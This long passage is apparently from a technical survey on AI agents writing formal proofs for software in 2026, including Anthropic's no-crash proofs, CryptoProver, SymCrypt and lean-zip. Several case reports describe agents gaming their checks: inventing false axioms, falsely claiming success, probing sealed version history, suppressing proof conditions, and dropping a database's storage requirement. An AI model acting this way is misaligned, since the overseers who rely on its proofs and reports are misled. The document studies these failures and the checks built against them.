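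Even the newest models struggle to find every error in a longer piece of work. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models on finding mistranslated phrases in mathematical statements that depend on surrounding definitions. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 47.8% on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. When a statement had two or more errors, the model found all of them only 4.5% of the time. Locating each error is harder than judging a whole statement, but a team repairing a specification needs to know where the errors are.

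### Human review

People misjudge specifications too, even short ones. In one benchmark that Silva and colleagues examined, human annotators had judged whether each specification captured its task. Of the 185 specifications the annotators called strong, 19 allow more than one answer. Unless those 19 tasks have several correct answers, about a tenth of the favourable judgements were wrong.

Reference specifications can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers labelled 36 of these as probably defective. One reference was missing a guarantee, and 11 AI-written specifications had failed the comparison with it. After the researchers restored the guarantee, 10 of the 11 turned out to be equivalent to the reference. Those 10 had been marked as failures even though they included the guarantee that the reference lacked.

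Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as a faithful translation. Zhang and colleagues had three people independently assess a random sample of translations, and each pair of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. Some disagreements were about whether a property counts as stated if it follows from an object's type.

Like Monty, Silva and colleagues' tool can help reviewers by giving them a concrete case to judge. Few people would notice at a glance that the ladder function's postcondition is too weak, since it sits among several correct-looking preconditions. It is much easier to say whether 0 is an acceptable answer for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463. For a larger program, the tool would first have to find an altered version that still passes verification.

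## Case reports: AI proving properties of existing libraries

Three projects published between August and October 2026 reduced the risk of faulty AI-written specifications by starting from a test program, a set of contracts or a published standard that people had already written. In each project, AI agents then wrote the proofs, mostly about code already in use. The projects differ widely in how much they proved.

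### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Claude had proved that 239 test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says the work was done because AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice.

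The test programs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running code on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. For each library, developers write at least one harness, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for a library that reads JSON, a common data format, might give the bytes to the parser and then free the memory the parser used.

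According to *Pre-QED*, the project turns each harness into a theorem in four steps:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code, it also inserts sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program if it accesses memory wrongly or does something with undefined behaviour. Without them, such an error might corrupt data silently.
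2. Software from Theorem combines the program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of that statement by hand.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software then generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

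The statement has this form:

The program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response from the modelled operating system, and every memory layout that the model allows.

A run that ends normally has no crashes, memory errors, failed assertions or endless loops. The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could replace the proof. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and the team could raise it by generating a new statement and repeating the proof.

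A proof about compiled code needs no formal definition of C, and a compiler bug can't invalidate it, because it concerns the instructions the compiler produced. Static linking, which copies every library a program needs into a single file, ensures that no code is missing from the proof. RISC-V has a fairly small instruction set, which makes the processor easier to model. Developers also don't have to rewrite old code in a language designed for verification.

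Few people run that file, though, because most computers have x86 or Arm processors and released software normally omits the sanitizers. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, since an out-of-bounds access in the C code would probably have triggered a sanitizer in the RISC-V version. But anyone using another version has to trust the compiler that made it.

### The scale of the proofs and the bugs they exposed

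Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The proof for a program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The proof for the JSON library cJSON took about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 is 23, though its proof establishes much more.

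*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives the total as a billion lines. The lower figure fits better with the size of a typical proof, because 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million. Either total is more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to read the proofs as long as Rocq's kernel is sound and the theorem statements are right.

While writing the proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Others appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to generate. The campaign to verify the Rust standard library, by contrast, found no new memory-safety vulnerability. Rust's compiler already prevents many of the errors that C allows, so the difference doesn't show that Claude's method is better at finding bugs.

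An agent that can change the code it is verifying could "fix" a library by disabling it, because a program that ignores its input and exits at once never crashes. The project therefore penalises patches and gives Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. The team also logs and audits every patch.

Tolmach and Klaus discuss a simpler way to find bugs with proof tools. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise another Anthropic product, the Claude Agent SDK, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which task runs first. The bugs were real, but any proof from such a run covers only the formal model that the AI wrote. Theorem's software avoids this problem by generating its statements directly from the compiled program.

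### What "does not crash" leaves out

The property Claude proved for the 239 programs is much weaker than functional correctness. A JSON parser that returned an empty result for every input would satisfy the theorem, because it would never crash.

Some harnesses check more than this. A harness for a compression library might compress the input x, decompress the result and stop with an error unless it gets x back. Proving that this harness never fails shows that compression loses no data, for the settings the harness uses. It doesn't show that the library follows the right file format or makes anything smaller, since a library that copied its input unchanged in both directions would also pass.

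In two other parts of the project, Claude did prove that code gives the right answer. It proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, follows the published standard, RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows formal rules for how Python programs behave.

Python has no official formal rules, so the second proof could have shown that the interpreter follows the wrong ones. To check this, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, about 850, as known edge cases. As with Cedar, such tests can miss rare differences.

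### One harness covers one way of using a library

*Pre-QED*, from fuzzing researchers at the National University of Singapore, makes the most detailed criticism of the project. A harness usually calls the library's functions in one fixed order, with some settings fixed, and the theorem covers only that use.

The example is a small invented library that reads data in pieces. A program opens a stream, calls a read function any number of times, and then closes the stream. The read function should never return more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly checks the number requested against the stream's total length.

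Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice:

- The first read returns bytes 0 to 39, which is correct.
- The second read starts at byte 40. Only 24 bytes remain, but 40 is less than the total of 64, so the function allows the request. It reads bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie outside the stream.

The harness in the example opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The total and remaining lengths are the same on the first read, so the bug never appears and the no-crash theorem is true for every input. But any program that reads twice can trigger the bug without breaking the library's rules.

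The Singapore team proposes solving this with verification harnesses, which translate the input bytes into a sequence of calls and allow only legal ones. Calls in random order might read from a stream that was never opened, and the resulting crash would be the caller's fault. A proof that a verification harness never crashes would cover every program that uses the library correctly.

The team used AI agents to build these harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and published them as challenges for AI provers. The proofs will be harder because they must handle call sequences of any length and data the library keeps between calls. The harnesses can also be unfaithful specifications, since an agent has to work out the rules for legal calls from the code and its documentation. If it makes the rules too strict, the proof won't cover some legitimate programs, as happens with an overly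 strict precondition.

This matters more for AI-written code than for OSS-Fuzz libraries, whose developers wrote their harnesses to find bugs. An agent that writes both a library and its harness could write a harness that barely uses the library, which would make the proof easy. A team would need to review the harness as carefully as any other specification.

The models of the computer are also limited to a single-threaded program, so they can't cover race conditions like those in Cherny's example. They exclude hardware faults and dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. According to the subtitle of EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. A phrase such as "123 verified libraries" would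 hide these limits. Keles, who is very optimistic about formal verification, complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

### CryptoProver's false success

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that aims to prove functional correctness. It uses a coding agent to write Verus proofs for existing Rust libraries without changing the code that runs. The researchers applied it mainly to Curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses.

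Human experts had already verified a version of this library. For their first experiment, the researchers replaced the experts' proofs with `admit()` in 1,178 places, which tells Verus to accept a claim without proof. The agent worked on these gaps for 52 hours over 24 runs, at a cost of $1,452, and reported that it had proved 97.1% of what Verus had to check.

An audit of the whole library found that the report was wrong. Eleven of the "proofs" depended on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of these axioms were false. Five other proofs were valid for the module the agent was working on but broke proofs in other modules.

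The worst axiom stated that every string of bytes is the compressed form of every point on the curve. Two different strings, s and t, would then both equal the compressed form of the same point p, so s = t, which is a contradiction. The axiom therefore had the same effect as `assume(false)`.

In a fresh session, the model wrote and proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45. Sun and colleagues traced the inventions to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record and drifted towards a goal it could fake meeting.

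The researchers gave the agent three rules: don't change the specifications, don't add axioms and don't break other modules. A program enforced the first rule, and it held in all 451 rounds of work. The other two appeared only in the agent's instructions, and the agent broke both.

### Eight mechanical checks

The researchers then built a program that ignores the agent's own report. After each round it runs Verus and applies up to eight checks.

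| Subject of the check | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Gaps | A round that doesn't reduce the number of unproved claims |
| Axioms | Any axiom name that wasn't there at the start |
| Specifications | Any change to the specification the agent is supposed to prove |
| Other modules | An edit to a file that no longer passes verification |
| Tools | Changes to the verifier's settings or to the checking program |
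| Version history | Commands that could recover the deleted human proofs |
| Protected files | Edits to the trusted library or other frozen files |
| Bypasses | Additional uses of `assume` or `external_body` |

Some of these checks are weak unless combined with others. The axiom check compares only names, so an agent could keep an old name and change the axiom's statement. In the main experiment, the check on protected files prevents this because the axioms are in frozen files.

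That experiment was harder than the first. The agent received the code, contracts for the library's main functions, and a trusted set of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. It had to write the proofs and the internal specifications, which describe the smaller functions inside the library.

An agent can't gain anything by making an internal specification too weak, because the internal specifications must be strong enough to prove the public functions' fixed contracts. Suppose a public function's contract requires the exact sum of two numbers modulo a prime P, and a helper computes it. If the agent specifies only that the helper's result is smaller than P, Verus will accept the helper but reject the public function, because it can't derive the exact sum from that specification.

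With Claude Fable 5, the system completed the job in 11.4 hours for $467. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors, and the result used only the 48 axioms supplied at the start. At one point the agent wrote a false internal specification, which it corrected after a machine-checked counterexample exposed the mistake. The older Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, in 62.3 hours for $857.

The researchers gave the same task to Fable 5 in an ordinary coding agent, without their search tools and checks. It claimed to have finished after 7.4 hours and $1,117, but seven compiler and verification errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look through the version history, which the researchers had sealed off. A single run doesn't show how often an unaided agent would fail, but the false claim of success matches what happened in the first experiment.

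The human proof took three people five months. Sun and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the agent's 11.4 hours, because people had already written the contracts, chosen the order of the proofs and built the trusted library. The model may also have seen parts of the published human proof during training. But 108 of the agent's 196 proof functions have no counterpart in the human version, and its proofs are about half as long, so it didn't simply reproduce that proof.

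The second library, RustCrypto's chacha20, implements an encryption method that the privacy tool Shadowsocks uses. Nobody had verified it before. People wrote a formal version of the encryption standard, RFC 8439, and Opus 4.8 completed the proof in 15 minutes for $4.14. The proof covers the portable code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions.

Both libraries suited the method, because one had a human proof for comparison and the other is small and follows a precise standard. The researchers also designed their checks while working on Curve25519-dalek. The checks block only the kinds of cheating the researchers foresaw. The proofs don't rule out timing leaks.

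### From Rust to Lean

Ho and colleagues verified parts of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library for Windows and Azure Linux. Microsoft is gradually rewriting the library from C into Rust. The researchers used Aeneas, which also helped verify the Lean kernel con-ron, to prove properties of the Rust code as its engineers had written it.

Aeneas translates Rust code into pure Lean functions, which have no memory or pointers to reason about. It works from an intermediate form of the program that the Rust compiler produces. The translation relies on Rust's rule that while a function has permission to change a piece of data, no other part of the program can read or change it. A function that changes data in place therefore has the same effect as one that returns a new value.

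One example, simplified from SymCrypt, reduces a number x modulo the prime Q = 3329, assuming that x is less than 2Q. Division is slow, so the code multiplies by a constant, R = 1,290,168, which is 2³² / Q rounded up. The Rust function replaces x with the answer. The Lean version takes four steps and returns the answer:

1. y = x × R
2. q = y / 2³², rounded down
3. z = q × Q
4. result = x − z

For x = 5000, y is 6,450,840,000 and q is 1, so the result is 5000 − 3329 = 1671.

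Rust's numbers have a fixed size, so steps 1, 3 and 4 could fail by going out of range. Aeneas makes each possible failure explicit in Lean, and the proof has to exclude it:

- Since x is less than 6658, y is below 9 billion, far less than the 64-bit limit of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.
- If x is less than Q, then q is 0, so z is 0 and the result is x.
- If x is at least Q, then q is 1, so z is Q and the result is x − Q. This can't be negative.

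In both cases the result is x modulo Q. Lean's automatic commands prove all this in two lines, but a real encryption algorithm has hundreds of such steps.

### What the SymCrypt project proved

The theorems cover about 16,700 lines of Rust. They show that the code gives the results its standard requires and never panics (stops with an error). The verified code includes SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers. SymCrypt already ships both. Much of the rest is experimental code, some of it written by AI agents. An agent wrote the Rust code for ML-DSA signatures by following the standard and existing SymCrypt code.

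People have to compare about 2,800 lines of Lean definitions with about 25,700 lines of published standards. The researchers kept the definitions as close to the standards as possible, often line by line, and ran official test data through them. They also proved that the definitions have properties claimed in the standards, for example that decryption reverses encryption. A copying mistake would probably make one of these proofs fail.

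One proof shows that ML-KEM's random sampling always stops. The algorithm takes numbers between 0 and 4095 from a stream of bytes and keeps those below 3329 until it has enough. If every number were too large, the loop would never end. The proof follows an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe that the stream eventually repeats and that each repetition includes a stretch of zeros. Zero is below 3329, so the loop must finish. An agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in less than an hour.

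The work also exposed errors in the code:

- In SHA-3, a program can request output in several pieces. If one request took three bytes of an eight-byte block, the next should begin with the remaining five and continue after them. The code instead wrote the following blocks over those five bytes.
- An assertion in ML-KEM claimed that a number was always less than Q, although it could equal Q.
- FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM, has a function that should return 255 if two lists are equal and 0 otherwise. It shifted a number by 8 bits when it should have shifted by 16. For the one-element lists [0] and [65535], it returned 255. This mistake could make the output depend on secret data when it shouldn't.

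SymCrypt's own testing had independently found the first error, and an outside audit had found the second. The third shows more clearly what a proof adds, because tests could miss an error in a function that works for equal lists and for many unequal ones. Lean proved the corrected function automatically.

### How the SymCrypt project used AI

Agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for 5,100 theorems, or about 7.5 lines of proof per line of Rust. The work followed fixed stages. Agents first helped translate the standard into Lean, studied the code, and wrote a theorem for every function without proving it yet. After people reviewed the main theorems, the agents wrote the proofs, but they couldn't change specifications, axioms or code during this stage without human approval.

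These limits were necessary because models still tried to add false assumptions or weaken what they had to prove. Ho and colleagues conclude that people must review the theorem statements carefully.

Verification cost a few dollars per line of Rust, much more than the five cents per line for the short VeriContest programs but far less than seL4's half a person-day per line. The project's first major proof, about one part of ML-KEM, took around six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify another algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review. Both better tools and better models contributed to this improvement.

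Newer models also did better with the same tools. Of three models tested on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 finished each proof in a single session. It was about 2.8 times faster than Opus 4.8 and 2.5 times cheaper. Seven proofs are a small sample, and the researchers chose them from their own project.

The verified code is also fast enough to use. SHA-3 ran 8% faster in Rust than in SymCrypt's C version, and ML-KEM's main operations ran 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The experimental code for SHA-2, an older hash function, was up to 40% slower, which would have exceeded the 2% limit Microsoft's product teams set for HACL\*.

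### Comparing the three projects

| | Anthropic and Theorem | CryptoProver | SymCrypt with Aeneas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | No crash, for most programs | Results match the contracts | Results match the standards; no panics |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Contracts and definitions written by people | Published standards, translated by people and AI |
| Code the proof covers | RISC-V machine code | Rust source code | Lean translation of Rust code |
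| Remaining gap to the running program | Users run other compiled versions | Rust compiler | Aeneas and the Rust compiler |
| Checker | Rocq's small kernel | Verus and the solver z3 | Lean's kernel, plus answers from compiled programs |
| Other things to trust | Harness; models of RISC-V and Linux | 48 axioms and the contracts | Models of processor instructions and parts of Rust's library |

Anthropic and Theorem's proofs are the closest to machine code and use the smallest checker, but for most of their programs they proved the weakest property, that the program never crashes. That property means the same thing for every program, so software can generate the statement to be proved without anyone studying the library, and Claude could work through 123 libraries. The other two teams proved correctness, which means something different for each algorithm, so they had to prepare and review definitions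 for every algorithm they verified.

The SymCrypt proofs also rely on assumptions that the table doesn't show. Some functions use special processor instructions, which the researchers modelled from the manufacturers' manuals. They wrote most of these models as ordinary Rust code and compared them with real processors, but 11 are axioms. Aeneas can't handle programs that run several tasks at once, and the proofs don't cover the code that connects the Rust functions to C programs. In the bug studies, unverified code of this kind contained most of the defects.

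Neither cryptographic project proved that its code is free of timing leaks. SymCrypt's developers instead test the compiled programs for leaks, which also covers mistakes the compiler introduces.

All three projects show that AI can write large proofs about existing code, but they provide little evidence about maintaining those proofs. Ho and colleagues report that agents took over much of the tedious repair work when code or tools changed, but they did not measure how much time this saved. Sun and colleagues call it an open question whether their proofs will remain maintainable as the library changes. The Anthropic proofs may be especially sensitive to changes because a small edit or a new compiler version can alter many machine instructions, and the team must then generate and prove a new statement. *Pre-QED* says that making verification as routine as fuzzing still requires several improvements,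 including cheaper proof generation and the reuse of proofs between programs that share code.

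## Case reports: new software written and proved by AI agents

A team relying on proofs for new AI-written software would have agents write the program, its proof and usually the specification. Agents have produced con-leche, Philipp's certificate checkers and the verified Python interpreter in roughly this way.

Three other projects from 2026 come closer to ordinary software. *The Prover Is the Judge* reports on a large collection of security software in SPARK. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had agents write an interpreter for RISC-V processor instructions in Rocq. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean, and de Moura described the result, lean-zip.

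| | SPARK collection | RISC-V interpreter | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 77,700 lines, 1,800 of them written by people | 1,859 lines of Rocq, which become 2,848 lines of C++ | Not given by de Moura |
| Time and cost | 16 hours of supervision and €150 for three of the modules | 30 minutes and 21 million tokens | Not given by de Moura |
| Main property proved | No run-time errors; correct results for some parts | Each instruction has the specified effects | Decompressing compressed data returns the original |
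| Specification | Agents wrote it and a person reviewed it | Agents wrote it and nobody reviewed it | An agent wrote it with little guidance |
| Outside the proof | Protocol logic, timing, compiler | Translation to C++, input and output | Speed, memory use, archive reader, Lean's runtime |

### Security software in SPARK

The SPARK collection contains routines for encryption, signatures and hashing; software for four network protocols; and a certificate authority, which issues digital identities. Some of these parts make up a chat program that runs without an ordinary operating system.

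GNATprove, the verifier for SPARK, proved 49,280 conditions, but it proved much more about some parts of the software than others. The cryptographic library accounts for 34,820 conditions in 33,100 lines, while the protocol and certificate software accounts for only 9,421 in 42,800 lines. The other 5,039 concern a lookup table whose code and contracts people wrote.

GNATprove established functional correctness for the SHA hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key agreement and the code that reads certificates. For all the post-quantum algorithms and protocols, the main result is the weaker guarantee that the program never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data.

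The agent worked from published standards to write tests, contracts and code, then ran GNATprove. When GNATprove couldn't prove a condition, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing contract, a weak loop invariant or a limit of the solver. Two conditions were too hard for the solvers, so the agent proved them in Isabelle. A human supervisor suggested strategies, chose among the agent's proposals and reviewed the specifications, but wrote none of the agent's code or proofs. The paper doesn't report how many bugs GNATprove exposed.

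#### Defects that passed every proof

One defect was in the agent's FrodoKEM encoder, which packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers. It always put two bits in each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Official test data for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

The other was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The two computers agree on a secret K and then derive several keys from it. Each key is a hash of K, a value H computed from the opening exchange, a letter X that identifies the key, and a session number:

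- the standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session)
- the agent's code: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session)

In a test against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening handshake succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted packet failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated successfully, because both would have derived the same wrong keys.

A stronger proof might not have helped if the specification had contained the same error. The paper therefore proposes that standards bodies publish machine-readable formal specifications. It also suggests having several agents implement a standard independently and comparing the results. The comparison would catch fewer errors if the agents used the same model and misread the standard in the same way.

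#### Cheating and cost

In its first attempt at ML-KEM, the agent used `pragma Assume`, SPARK's equivalent of `assume`, to suppress failing conditions. The supervisor noticed and added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then marked many parts of the code `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which makes GNATprove skip them. Code that handles network connections needs that setting, so a script can't simply forbid it, and a person still has to review how the agent uses it.

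The paper estimates that supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less labour than verification by hand, but this rests on a single comparison. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and prove a similar FrodoKEM program. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, which gives the factor of 40. The factor of 20 allows for review and time spent preparing the agent's instructions. The ratio would probably have been lower in a comparison with an experienced developer.

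The agent's FrodoKEM code also repeats the same logic for each version, so anyone who changes that logic later will have to change every copy and its proof.

### A processor interpreter in Rocq

Rocq works best with pure functions, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else. A useful program also has to read files and print output. Fang and Xiong's system therefore divides the project before writing any code:

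1. One agent turns the RISC-V manual's description of each instruction into a plan. The plan lists the data types, the pure functions, the properties to prove and the tasks left to ordinary code.
2. A second agent writes the pure functions in Rocq, and a third states and proves the properties. When a proof fails, Rocq shows what remains to be proved, and the agents try again.
3. A tool called Crane translates the functions into C++ and discards the proofs.
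4. The system connects the result to 88 lines of ordinary C++, which handle input and output.

The instruction JALR, for example, jumps to a new place in the program and records where to return. Suppose it is at address 100, the register it reads holds 2001 and the offset is 4. The processor adds the register value and the offset to get 2005, sets the last binary digit to 0, and jumps to the result, 2004. It stores 104, the address of the next instruction, as the return address. The agents proved that the interpreter computes both addresses as specified, that the jump address is always even, and that the instruction changes nothing else.

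No person looked at the specifications after the run began, and some of them offer little independent protection. The property for the jump address, for example, uses the same helper functions as the code. One helper, `sext_from`, extends the 12-bit offset to 32 bits while preserving its sign. If the agent had written it incorrectly, the mistake would appear in both the code and the specification, and the proof could still pass.

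The finished interpreter passed 265 tests, but a language model wrote the tests too. It also ran on 98.2 million random inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging, though this wouldn't reveal an instruction that produced a wrong result. Comparing the interpreter with an existing formal model of RISC-V would be a more independent check.

Fang and Xiong also assume that Crane translates correctly. One risk is that a number could grow too large for the C++ version, which stores whole numbers in 64 bits with a maximum of 2⁶³ − 1, while Rocq sets no limit. This interpreter probably stays within the limit, because its largest intermediate value is likely to be a 32-bit number shifted left by 31 places, which is at most 2⁶³ − 2³¹. But if someone added multiplication, the product of two 32-bit numbers could be almost 2⁶⁴, and the C++ program could give wrong answers even though the theorems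 remained true in Rocq.

#### Comparison with other agent projects

Fang and Xiong gave the same task to a version of their system that used Dafny. After 30 minutes it had written 2,070 lines but hadn't completed the verification. The solver kept timing out without reporting a cause, so the agent had little to guide its next attempt. Fang and Xiong conclude that proof assistants suit AI agents better than solver-based tools do. One run with each tool is weak evidence for this conclusion, and the SPARK agent, which relied mostly on solvers, completed every module it attempted.

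They also believe theirs is the largest runnable program with a verified core that an agent has built fully automatically. Two months earlier, *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) had described ten agents that built a small programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines of Lean. De Moura wrote none of the code but did tell one stuck agent to read the documentation, so that project was not fully automatic.

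### What lean-zip's theorem guarantees

Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of zlib and ran the library's existing tests on it. It then proved several properties, of which this is the most important:

If the data is smaller than 1 GB, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, for every compression level.

The size limit comes from a fixed budget of steps that Claude used to complete the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

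Like the compression harness in the previous section, the theorem doesn't require compression to make the data smaller, and it doesn't limit running time or memory. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, so a decompressor could satisfy it and still fail on every file compressed by other programs. The evidence that lean-zip handles those files comes from zlib's tests.

Attackers can send files that no honest compressor would produce. Gopinathan, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files in April 2026. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code had been verified, and told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million test runs, and found two bugs:

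- To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime could then write far more data than the reserved space could hold. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes triggered the bug, which affected every version of Lean at the time.
- lean-zip's archive reader trusted the size stated in a ZIP file's header. A tiny file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

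Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which Gopinathan considers the more remarkable result. But Lean prevents most such errors even in programs without theorems, and the unverified archive reader had none either. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Lean is a safe programming language than that the compression proof is valuable.

### Proofs as guardrails for optimisation

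De Moura argues that proofs can make AI-written software faster as well as safer. A slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification. A person reviews it, and an agent writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. The fast version can be as complicated as needed, because nobody has to understand it to know that the results match.

lean-zip's agents worked in a similar way. According to Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, they repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, and a change counted only if the proof still worked. Separate benchmarks measured whether the change had helped. In one of these, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a library written in Rust. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

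Optimisation makes gaps in the specification more dangerous, because the agent looks for anything it can give up to make the code faster. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by abandoning the requirement to store the data. The result passed every test. A proof would have stopped this only if the specification required the database to keep its data.

#### An extreme case: FizzBuzz

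In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) applies the method to a children's counting game. Players count upwards, replacing multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz" and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". Programmers have competed for years to write programs that print this sequence as fast as possible.

Over several weeks, agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code, the human-readable form of processor instructions. One Lean theorem proves that, for any n, the program prints exactly the first n lines of the game. The proof covers runs with up to 64 parallel threads, and AI-written proofs about concurrent code are rare. The program's slowest run produced 334 GB per second. The record for a human-written program was 224 GB per second, set on an older processor, but Gopinathan reports that the agents' program is also faster when both run on the same machine.

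As with Anthropic and Theorem's proofs about machine code, users don't have to trust a compiler, but they do have to trust the agent-built model of the processor and Linux. zkSecurity describes a similar approach, in which Claude Code writes RISC-V assembly and proves it correct in Lean.

FizzBuzz suits this method unusually well because anyone can check its specification in a minute, while the fast program is extremely hard to read. For many business applications, even a simple version that everyone agrees is correct would be hard to write.

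### What ordinary teams could expect

These are small projects by motivated experts, and they don't show what ordinary teams would achieve. Morrison helps develop Lean, and Gopinathan is a verification researcher. The SPARK supervisor knew enough to recognise when the agent was cheating and when it should switch to Isabelle. The experts also chose their own tasks, most of which had a precise published standard. De Moura acknowledges that zlib is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system.

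ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes the experience of a more typical user, an engineer who was still learning Lean. The engineer built a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and had language models prove four properties of the table the decoder uses.

The decoder moves between numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol, and the next few bits of the file determine which state follows. In a small example with 16 states, five of them stand for the symbol B:

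| State for B | States that can follow |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0–1 |
| 15 | 2–3 |
| 2 | 4–7 |
| 5 | 8–11 |
| 8 | 12–15 |

Each of the 16 possible next states appears exactly once in the right-hand column. If one were missing, the encoder would sometimes be unable to represent a B. The proof covers every table the function can build, not just the three sample tables the standard provides for testing. The models took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, but they had to rewrite some of the engineer's code to make the proof easier.

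The theorem applies only when the function returns a table, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. The three sample tables show that this function does not always fail. The proof covers only the table. The finished decoder ran ten times slower than the standard program. The engineer also tried to link Lean functions to verified assembly code, but the method worked only for tiny functions.

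ImperialViolet also suggests that the effort of proving things may grow too quickly in larger systems, where changing one precise type can force changes throughout the program. lean-zip's agents kept a proof working through many changes to the code, but the program's purpose stayed the same. In most companies the requirements change as well, so someone would have to revise and review the theorems along with the code.

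## Surveys and certification practice: what engineers and authorities accept

Even a sound proof of the right property is useful only if the people who buy, use and approve the software accept it as evidence. Surveys show what stops engineers from using formal verification, and certification standards set out when a proof can replace tests. The main aviation and security standards accept proofs, but their rules were written for human developers.

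### Who answered the surveys

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018, updated until 2020) reports an online survey of 216 engineers, researchers and students. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol) reports 130 replies from 170 prominent experts invited. Both covered formal methods in general, which include proofs but also techniques such as model checking, an automatic search through the states of a simplified model. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) is based on hour-long interviews about proofs only.

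| | Gleirscher and Marmsoler | Garavel and colleagues | Brugger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2017 to March 2019 | June 2020 | Published in October 2025 |
| Answers | 216 | 130 | 30 interviews, 29 of them analysed |
| Respondents | Mostly people with experience of formal methods | Invited experts | 21 from universities or the public sector, 9 from industry |
| Leading obstacle | Scaling to large systems | Engineers' lack of training | The expertise that proofs demand |

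Most of these people already worked with formal methods, and 17 of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees were developing a tool they used. They know the obstacles at first hand, so their complaints deserve attention, but their opinions are much weaker evidence that verification works. All 130 of Garavel and colleagues' experts thought that formal methods definitely or probably improve safety, but opinions don't measure how many bugs remain. Even among these experts, 38% thought that people could definitely or probably design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and several gave aeroplanes as an example.

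### The obstacles they named

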